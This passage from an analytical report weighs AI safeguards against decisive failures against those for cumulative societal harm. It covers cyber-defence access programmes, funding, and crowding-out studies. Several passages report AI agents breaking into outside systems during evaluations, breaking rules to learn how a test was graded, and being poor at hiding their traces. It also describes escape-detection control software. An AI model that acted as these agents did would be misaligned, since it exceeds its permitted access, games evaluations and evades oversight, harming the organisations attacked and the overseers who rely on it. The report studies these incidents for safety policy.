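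In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Tim Fernholz reports the complaint that defenders are at a disadvantage if they can't use the best models, while attackers can take open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and remove the safeguards. This complaint will become stronger as open-weight models improve. According to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, expected in July 2026 that open-weight models might match that month's frontier models within 9 to 12 months. By that estimate, holding a model back gives defenders at most a year, and helps them only if they use the time. There is a larger dispute about whether limiting the spread of AI weakens resilience more generally.

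### Access for approved defenders

OpenAI has tried to serve both aims by giving its strongest tools to selected users. Its Daybreak programme has two levels (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Daybreak Blue provides its main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised cyber models to approved organisations for more sensitive work. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by early September 2026.

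OpenAI announced on 3 September that it would commit $1 billion to extend Daybreak to defenders with little money, starting in the United States with water and power companies, local governments, community banks and similar organisations. It wants them to use this support within six months, by about March 2027, slightly before ENISA estimates that open-weight models will catch up. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) points out that the commitment is subsidised access, not cash. The commitment also includes training, technical support and partnerships, but OpenAI doesn't give a figure for each, so the programme may cost it much less than $1 billion.

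OpenAI has commercial reasons too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had faced scrutiny since its agents breached Hugging Face. A water company that builds its defences around subsidised models may have to pay full price later.

Money for tools solves only part of the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), infrastructure operators have long lacked staff and time as well as money. OpenAI plans to train some of them in a pilot with MS-ISAC, which helps American public bodies share information about cyber threats. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the company hasn't said how many defenders will take part at first.

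There are no published results from the $1 billion programme itself. Related projects have produced some, and most of the figures come from OpenAI and its partners:

| Project | Reported result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, with the security company Trail of Bits | 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects by 25 October 2026; 679 patches written and 466 accepted | A finding isn't a confirmed serious flaw |
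| Review of 27 software projects by ENISA and CERT-EU | Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible issues they assessed | Also covers models from other companies |
| CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team | Six vulnerabilities found in MikroTik's router software; the fixes stopped attacks already under way | One product, with experts directing the work |

The Polish case is the most convincing, because someone checked that the fixes blocked real attacks. Both this case and the European review appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, so OpenAI chose which successes to describe.

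When OpenAI launched Patch the Planet, it acknowledged that "discovery alone does not protect users" (*Patch the Planet*, 2026). Only 34% of the project's findings had a patch, and 23% had one that the software's maintainers had accepted. Even an accepted patch protects nobody until people install it. Trail of Bits also found 21 new faults in a sample of more than 130 accepted changes, though it reported that none broke a security protection. If finding flaws becomes easier and fixing them stays slow, more access could leave maintainers with a longer list of problems and attackers with more chances to use them.

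Access checks that let in defenders may also let in criminals. Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Within two hours a model had found a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but a criminal with a valid licence might have passed the same check. Justicz also thinks that OpenAI has since made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, which would hinder both criminals and honest users.

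Better alignment could ease this conflict a little. In November 2026, OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it says is trained to find flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. After the Hugging Face breach, a power company would have good reason to want an agent that stays within such limits before giving it access to its network. So far, only OpenAI's own word supports the claim, but if it holds up, research on controlling AI agents will have made a societal safeguard more usable.

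OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that applies the idea to biology. It offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to vetted developers and to American and allied government partners. Fourth Eon Biosecurity wants to use the model to screen orders for synthetic DNA by what a sequence would do, which could catch a dangerous design that isn't on any list of known pathogens. Another partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, aims to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat.

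The partners describe plans and have no results yet. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* says OpenAI expects such partnerships to produce evidence about resilience and to inform its own safeguards and tests. Screening could plausibly do both, since a disguised order that gets past Fourth Eon's software might show OpenAI what its models should refuse.

Biology leaves less room for mistakes than software does, because a maintainer can publish a patch within hours of writing it, while even an ambitious vaccine programme needs months. If a vetted user leaked a dangerous capability, the attack might come long before the defence. But many biodefence tasks, such as modelling an epidemic, don't require instructions for making a weapon, so OpenAI can help those defenders without giving them access to its models' most dangerous abilities.

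In the table below, "evidence" means someone has observed the effect, at least on a small scale, and "argument" means the case rests on reasoning, plans or a company's unchecked claim.

| Research area | Effect on the other side | Direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Similar methods can test for bias and detect deception | Benefit | Evidence of shared methods; argument that one side taught the other |
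| Reducing flattery and bad advice | Makes some dangerous behaviour rarer | Benefit | Evidence from laboratory experiments |
| Automated behaviour tests | One tool covers both kinds of harm | Benefit | Evidence that the tool exists, not that it reduces harm |
| Incident records and usage data | May reveal both kinds of harm | Benefit | Argument |
| Keeping AI agents within set limits | Makes them safer for defenders to use | Benefit | Argument |
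| Taxation and tracking of human influence | Neither gains much from alignment or gives much back | Almost none | Argument |
| Making AI obey its owners | Could help a small group concentrate power | Damage | Argument |
| Secrecy and refusals | Keep some tools from defenders | Damage | Evidence from users' reports; size unknown |
| Restricted access for cyber defence | Fixes flaws, but may also admit attackers | Mostly benefit | Evidence, largely from OpenAI and its partners |
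| Restricted access for biodefence | Could speed up screening and vaccines | Benefit intended | Argument |

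## Do the two compete for the same people, money and attention?

Shared tools make both kinds of work cheaper, but an engineer can do only one job at a time and a funder can spend each dollar only once. *Crowding out* happens when one kind of work loses money, staff or attention because another kind gains them. To show this, someone has to find a loss and trace it to the other kind's gain. A small budget for limiting cumulative harm isn't enough to prove crowding out, because it might have been just as small if nobody had worried about extinction.

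### Public attention

Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

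Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI catastrophe. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

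The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the P values here are corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
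| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, by about 5% of the scale's range, and the fall narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Study 3 had more participants and found no fall. Its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the result. Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

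This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a ten, so they didn't have to choose between them the way a newspaper editor with one front page does.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

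Campaigners do have to choose, because an advertisement has room for only one or two messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting public movement, and say that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy, campaign and policy organisations, so independent researchers should repeat the test. If they are right, a campaigner who fears extinction has a practical reason to talk about unemployment. But voters who join because of unemployment may demand laws about that, and lose interest once they have them.

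Both causes may also lose more attention to other issues than to each other. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, voters placed AI near the bottom of a list of 30 issues, far below the cost of living.

### Attention in government

Crowding out is more plausible in a legislature than in a survey, because committees have limited time. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments didn't have to set an agenda or divide a budget, so their answers can't show how legislators would behave. Better evidence would be a committee that dropped a hearing on a hiring software bill to hold one on a frontier model bill, or an agency that moved its fraud investigators to testing for biological weapons.

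*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains why such evidence is hard to find. The distraction argument holds only if talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect draws effort away from present harms. Either step can fail. Investment rose along with talk of extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry.

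The record in government is mixed. California passed its law on catastrophic risk and its law on companion chatbots in the same year, so one didn't prevent the other. Britain's institute gave up work on bias when it changed its name, but it took on fraud at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The British case fits their argument, though it doesn't show that fear of extinction led the institute to drop its work on bias.

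### How many researchers are there?

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many of the other risks from AI.

The larger figure, 1,000, is based on a 2025 tally of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff at AI safety organisations. Many of the non-technical staff are policy researchers and campaigners. Some work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mainly study AI's present effects on society, so the figure includes people who work on cumulative harm. The tally also leaves out many university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. 600 is probably a better estimate for alignment and control alone, though it may be too low.

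The figure of "tens" is less certain. 80,000 Hours gives it as the number of people who focus directly on the use of AI to concentrate power, but its note cites a book of economic history. The figure also leaves out competition lawyers and constitutional scholars who work on parts of the problem under other names.

The smaller field has more to lose when the two compete for staff. Suppose 30 people work on a neglected risk and 1,000 on alignment. If alignment organisations hire ten of the 30, the smaller field loses a third of its people while the larger one grows by 1%. Neither 80,000 Hours nor the tally tracks where people worked before, so we can't tell from them whether this has happened.

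### Do they need the same skills?

Two fields compete for researchers only if the same person could work in either. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The models identified 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and accountability. About 94% of the safety papers and 69% of the ethics papers relied on metrics calculated by computer. Both fields therefore have work for people who can run experiments on models.

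The two efforts differ more in the other skills they use. Studies of human participants appeared in 10.5% of the ethics papers but only 1.1% of the safety papers. Many societal safeguards need people who rarely publish at these conferences, such as tax lawyers and epidemiologists. Competition should be strongest over machine learning researchers, who could switch between measuring bias and testing for dangerous abilities.

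Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, apparently without drawing large numbers of people out of ethics. Ethics papers increased almost fourfold, from 318 to 1,213, while the total number of accepted papers almost tripled. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025, while safety had reached 6.4%. Silva counts papers and doesn't follow individual researchers, so the decline in ethics' share could reflect people changing fields or newcomers choosing safety.

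Safety and ethics also correspond only roughly to the two kinds of harm. Only 28 of Silva's safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. About 72% were on interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), all of which can help against either kind of harm.

### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and classified them by keywords. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

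A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs containing one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When the researchers' field labels were shuffled at random, the figure was 21.5%. The two fields are therefore further apart than chance would produce, but not dramatically so.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the link between the fields depends on very few people, since 58% of the shortest routes between them pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. This is limited evidence of a divide, because the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from having a few prolific authors at the centre of the network.

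In the same data, about 51% of authors counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. Many researchers may therefore be able to work on either problem, even if they seldom collaborate with people on the other side. Co-authorship data can't settle this, because they only show who works together.

Separate communities may compete less for staff, since they hire through different networks, but they also miss each other's findings. Silva cites several papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. All were published as ethics research, and none of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva concludes that the safety field has decided whose harm counts as a catastrophe. Whether or not Silva is right, a developer who reads only safety research could miss harm from its own safeguards.

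### Was the money new?

Most of the growth in AI safety funding in 2026 seems to be new money, partly because the OpenAI Foundation entered the field. The funders' published figures don't show that any of them cut work on jobs or democracy to pay for alignment.

If one kind of work lost funding to the other, the public might not be able to tell. Suppose Coefficient had planned to give $50 million to research on unemployment but gave it to an alignment organisation instead. That would be crowding out, but the public would see only a larger alignment grant. Someone could also object to how Coefficient spent its extra money without claiming that anyone lost a grant. Evidence on crowding out can't answer that objection, because it is about priorities.

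### Can organisations absorb it?

The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 is a lot of money for a small field. If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 tally cost $300,000 a year, the whole workforce would cost $330 million, leaving $1.52 billion to pay for about 5,000 more people. Technical staff numbers have been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate the field would take about nine years to add that many.

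The real gap is smaller because some grants cover several years, the tally misses many researchers, and projects can spend millions of dollars on computing power without hiring anyone. Political work can use up money even faster. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, for example, spent about $1.1 billion.

Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with three grant investigators, or about $47 million each. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, has written that when his team tripled in size, it made roughly three times as many grants with no apparent drop in quality, and that a shortage of grantmakers still often held it back.

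If people are the main limit, the two kinds of work compete less for money than their budgets suggest. An extra $10 million for research on AI and wages would take little from alignment, because alignment organisations would struggle to hire many more good researchers with that money. Persuading a senior alignment researcher to change fields could harm alignment more, for much less money. Some work on cumulative harm also needs few specialists relative to its budget. In OpenResearch's $60 million cash study, for example, most of the money went to participants.

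### Anthropic's staff moves in 2026

Inside a company, managers can move people between jobs in days. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers moved to safeguards and security from pretraining (the first stage of building a model) or reinforcement learning (which trains it with rewards). Product teams stopped developing most new features.

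Anthropic says it began the security drive in early April because its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and its own use of AI agents had outgrown older controls. The discovery that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests did not prompt the drive, because the investigation that uncovered those breaches didn't start until July. By early summer, most teams had already met the conditions for returning to their old work.

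It responded to the breaches largely with pauses and new technical controls. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them. It then built software that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person.

Anthropic doesn't report that any work on cumulative harm lost staff. It says that people came from teams working on products, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and doesn't mention its economists or societal impacts researchers. However, it says the security drive took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary, so there may have been losses it doesn't list. Some of the postponed product features might also have protected users. Work on cumulative harm also gained something, because the drive included privacy work, which mostly limits that kind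 of harm.

On this evidence, safeguards gained mainly by drawing resources from new products. OpenAI's security sprint after the Hugging Face breach also interrupted production engineering. The two causes therefore don't always have to share a fixed safety budget inside AI companies. The 150 engineers weren't in that budget in March, and Anthropic could have assigned some of them to reducing fraud or emotional dependence without taking anyone away from security.

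### Evidence from climate policy

People working on climate policy have had a similar argument for decades. Cutting emissions limits how much the climate changes, while adaptation, such as building sea walls, limits the damage from the change that happens anyway. Some environmentalists feared that talk of adaptation would make people less willing to cut emissions. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, but later said he had been wrong to resist adaptation.

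Experiments have mostly not found the effect he feared. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no sign that reading about adaptation weakened Americans' support for cutting emissions. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2021) tested this in four countries and concluded that adaptation and emissions cuts don't undermine each other. These results agree with Hoes and Gilardi's and have the same weakness, which is that they measure opinions rather than budgets.

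Adapting to climate change gets far less money than cutting emissions. The Climate Policy Initiative, which tracks climate spending, found that adaptation received about 5% of the world's climate finance in 2021 and 2022. Investors will pay for a solar farm because it sells electricity, but a sea wall usually earns nothing, so the gap doesn't prove that emission cuts took money from adaptation. AI has a similar imbalance between safeguards that companies can sell and safeguards that they can't.

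The climate comparison fails in two ways. First, emission cuts and adaptation protect against the same hazard, as model safeguards and disease surveillance do against an engineered pandemic. Preventing a pandemic and limiting job losses address different hazards, so people have less reason to think that progress on one makes the other unnecessary. Second, the fields differ in size. Millions of people work on climate change, according to 80,000 Hours, so moving a few hundred engineers from wind turbines to flood defences barely affects either. A shift of that size would matter much more in AI safety, where a few hundred people are a large part of the field.

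## Should protection against decisive failures come first?

Funders and governments have to set priorities even if neither kind of work has so far taken many resources from the other. Some would put preventing decisive failures first. Others would give both kinds of harm equal attention, build resilience first, or have each funder look for what the others have missed.

### No second attempt

People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by making mistakes with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that this can't work for existential risks, because a society that has destroyed itself can't apply the lesson. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020)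 that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, and then take as long as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants.

Both give great weight to future generations, but someone who cares only about people alive today can reach the same conclusion if the risk is high enough. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade above 10%, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). Hinton called the estimate "not unreasonable". A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and still 8 million if Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high.

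Prospect complains that few journalists asked where such figures came from. The complaint is fair, because knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on how it might kill everyone, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. But doubts about how he reached it don't show that the risk is close to zero.

A bigger problem is that Bostrom's and Ord's arguments give priority to existential catastrophes, some of which could happen slowly. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, however long it takes. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", but he also warns that humanity could get stuck in a world that nobody wants and nobody can organise others to change. Gradual disempowerment could end in such a world. People who accept these arguments therefore need a further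 reason to put decisive failures first.

80,000 Hours mentions the hope that aligned AI could help with the slower problems, which is one possible reason to put protection against decisive failures first. If AI systems could do the work of thousands of economists and lawyers, they might design a replacement for income tax in weeks. A grant for the same work today would buy very little by comparison.

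But the help could come too late. 80,000 Hours imagines a company's board that tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had a far better business strategy. Officials might want to change a public service but no longer understand the AI that runs it. By then, even if an AI system could write an excellent plan for restoring human influence, nobody would have the power to carry it out.

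Supporters can reply that AI could start helping well before then, while governments still depend on voters and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. This works only if useful help arrives before institutions lose their power, and nobody knows which will happen first.

Suppose cumulative harm has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and later help from AI would cut this to 1% if institutions could still use that help. If the chance that they could is 50%, waiting leaves an average risk of 3%. Raising that chance to 75% would lower the risk to 2%. So even a funder who accepts the whole argument has a reason to spend something now on keeping courts, parliaments and regulators able to overrule AI systems.

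### Equal attention

Kasirzadeh wants researchers to keep studying how superintelligence could fail, and to give equal attention to "how social risks compound into existential threats". The latter would include a study of how unemployment, distrust and cyberattacks make one another worse, but a study of whether hiring software rejects older applicants wouldn't count by itself.

She argues that such compounding could end in catastrophe, that this is not inherently less plausible than a decisive failure, and that a field that ignored it would miss risks that build up gradually. These are good reasons to study compounding more than researchers do now, but they don't establish that it deserves an equal share of the effort. Having no reason to think one route less likely isn't evidence that both are equally likely. Even if they were, progress on one might take much more effort, which changes the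 best split in the budget model. A new field might also need only a few dozen people to find out whether the danger is real.

One argument for an even split, which Kasirzadeh doesn't make, is that it limits the damage when nobody knows which risk is larger. But as the budget model showed, the result depends on which scenarios a funder takes seriously, so this argument will mostly persuade people who already think the two risks are of similar size.

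Kasirzadeh considers a more practical objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because her account is more realistic than the paperclip maximiser scenario and shows what to monitor.

A realistic threat can still be hard to monitor. She compares cumulative harm to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. Climate scientists can add up emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but deepfakes, lost jobs and hacked refrigerators have no common unit. Her comparison with financial regulators is more useful, because they track many different measures to spot danger to a whole system. But most of them failed to see the 2008 crisis coming, which shows how hard the task is.

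### Resilience first

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for shifting attention towards slower harms, such as job losses, inequality and the decline of the free press. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they think these harms are unlikely to become existential, and they worry less about attackers than about companies and governments using AI to pursue their ordinary interests. They still consider AI important. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan compares it to electricity and expects its effects to unfold over decades.

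Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a dilemma about how widely powerful AI should be available. A government that fears superintelligence will want only a few companies to have it, so that it can watch them all, while one that fears criminals, monopolies and authoritarian rulers will want many people to have it, so that defenders are well equipped and nobody gains too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. They also reject using probabilities to decide, because there is no record of similar catastrophes or precise model to base them on, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

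They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. They divide resilience into four groups of measures:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to be more open;
- defending against particular dangers, with early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
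- spreading AI and power over it more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They admit that wider access could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend widening access cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with open models, since a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

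The phrase "no regret" is also too generous when money is limited, because funding work that is certain to help can mean passing up work that would do more good on average. Suppose $10 million for media literacy would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points whatever happens, while the same money for alignment would have an even chance of lowering it by one point or achieving nothing. The alignment grant would lower the risk by 0.5 points on average, five times as much as the media-literacy grant.

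Their objections to limiting the spread of AI are stronger. If every product relies on a few models, one flaw can expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Limits also deny defenders useful tools and allow only a few companies' employees to study the best models closely. A government that relies on limits may neglect its other defences and be unprepared when a model leaks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds that keeping dangerous abilities scarce for more than a few months would take ever stricter controls on research and publication.

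Critics doubt there will be enough time to build resilience. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in 2026 that AI, unlike cars, may be able to improve itself, and so could rapidly develop abilities that strain the economy, the law and government. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies for resilience may be right anyway, because strong defences are more urgent if AI is not a normal technology.

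### What the 2026 incidents changed

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 argument that an AI system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation, before they had proved themselves.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

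They now call for urgent investment in AI control, meaning restricting and monitoring an agent from outside so that it can't do harm even if it tries. They think extra money would do more good there than in alignment. Control is a model-level safeguard when a developer confines its own agents, so their position is now somewhat closer to that of people who put decisive failures first. They still want strong defences elsewhere, because neither alignment nor control stops criminals who run a model for their own ends.

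Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, puts more of the blame on the world's software. He says people who worry about AI cyberweapons miss the main point that civilisation runs on badly written code full of undiscovered flaws (Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*, 2026). Better software would protect against both human and AI attackers. But an AI developer can confine its agents much sooner than the rest of the world can repair its software.

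Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the incidents support part of their original argument, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". If dangerous behaviour always appears first in a mild form, developers do get a second attempt.

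This evidence is weaker than it looks. An agent that hid its traces well would be missing from the record, so the known incidents tend to make agents look clumsy. A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is still unclear whether companies will.

Governments may be an even bigger obstacle to resilience. Legislatures, agencies and businesses have to work together to build it, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the American federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They propose that governments get better at ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. The advice is sensible, but it makes their plan depend on the institutions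 whose record they criticise.

### Letting each funder specialise

Many people in effective altruism would avoid ranking the two kinds of work in general. They would ask what the next dollar can achieve given what others already fund, and would lean towards neglected problems. A foundation whose staff think decisive failures are the greater danger could still concentrate on job losses, because Coefficient Giving already spends so much on alignment.

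Specialising also lets organisations use what they know. Suppose two funders have $10 million each. For every million, the first can complete three good projects on decisive failures or one on cumulative harm, while the second can complete one on decisive failures or two on cumulative harm. If both divide their money evenly, together they complete 20 projects on decisive failures and 15 on cumulative harm. If each funds only the kind of project it does best, they complete 30 and 20.

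When funders specialise, some harms can fall outside every funder's speciality. A funder of model testing and a funder of research on jobs could both do excellent work without either noticing that hospitals' AI agents had begun to hoard saline. Funders can also all choose the same neglected problem. If ten of them each give $10 million to a problem that could use $20 million, it gets five times what it needs while other problems get nothing.

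Supporters can answer that a harm nobody is responsible for is by definition neglected, so a funder who follows the rule should eventually find it. Publishing rejected applications, with the applicants' consent, would help, since a list of grants doesn't show which good ideas went unfunded. This could work where the problem is a lack of money. But while a grant can pay someone to monitor the hospitals' orders, it can't give them the authority to stop the agents.

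Funders may also rely on the same advice about which problems are neglected. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its largest funder. If 80,000 Hours and Coefficient, the field's largest funder, overlook the same problem, following 80,000 Hours's advice won't correct that. The funding doesn't make its rankings of problems wrong, and 80,000 Hours does encourage work on gradual disempowerment.

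### What evidence could settle the disagreement?

The answer depends heavily on how likely each route to catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. For AI, the nearest equivalent to those measurements is experiments on whether models develop dangerous goals that nobody gave them. In the Hugging Face attack, agents broke rules to find out how the test graded them. This shows that agents will break rules to complete a task, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI system would seek power over people.

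To study the slower route, Kasirzadeh proposes modeling how disruptions worsen one another and checking the models against historical data. Researchers could start with the 2008 financial crisis, testing whether a model that uses only earlier data predicts how far the damage spread. Success would make the method more credible, but it wouldn't show that AI could cause a permanent collapse.

The Industrial Revolution offers some evidence on whether people can reverse cumulative harm. The economist Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, wages grew by 123% and output per worker by 90%. Workers eventually shared in the gains, but many who lived through the early decades died before that happened.

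The recovery also took place in an economy that needed workers, who could strike and later vote. If AI replaced most human labour, people would lose much of that bargaining power, so the British case is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about ordinary inequality. More direct evidence would come from organisations that try to take work back from AI. For example, a tax office's dependence is still reversible if it can return to human decisions within a month, but may not be if it no longer employs anyone who understands the rules.

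Some safeguards take much longer to build than others. A company can confine its agents within weeks, while a new tax system may take a decade. If a decisive failure could happen within two years, the quick measures should come first, including some societal safeguards such as repairing the software in power stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change offers limited comfort here, because they apply it to the labour market, where companies have to reorganise before AI changes much. They point out that attackers don't have to wait for companies to reorganise, and in September 2026 they thought AI agents might soon make widespread cyberattacks possible. Thompson's fear of rapid self-improvement depends on whether AI can do AI research. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, reports early evidence from two case studies that agents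 can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are very few, and developers have released stronger models since.

The hope that aligned AI will solve the slower problems assumes that people would follow its advice. Governments have often ignored good advice, including experts' long-standing warnings that they spent too little on preventing pandemics. Bad experiences with AI, such as New York City's chatbot telling businesses to break the law, could make officials more reluctant to follow its advice. Individuals may instead rely on AI too much, since Sharma and colleagues found that some users handed personal decisions to Claude.

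For the plan to work, governments would have to follow good advice from AI and still be able to reject bad advice. Agencies could start testing this now by recording which AI recommendations their staff adopt, reject or later reverse, and by occasionally switching the system off to see whether the staff can still do the job.
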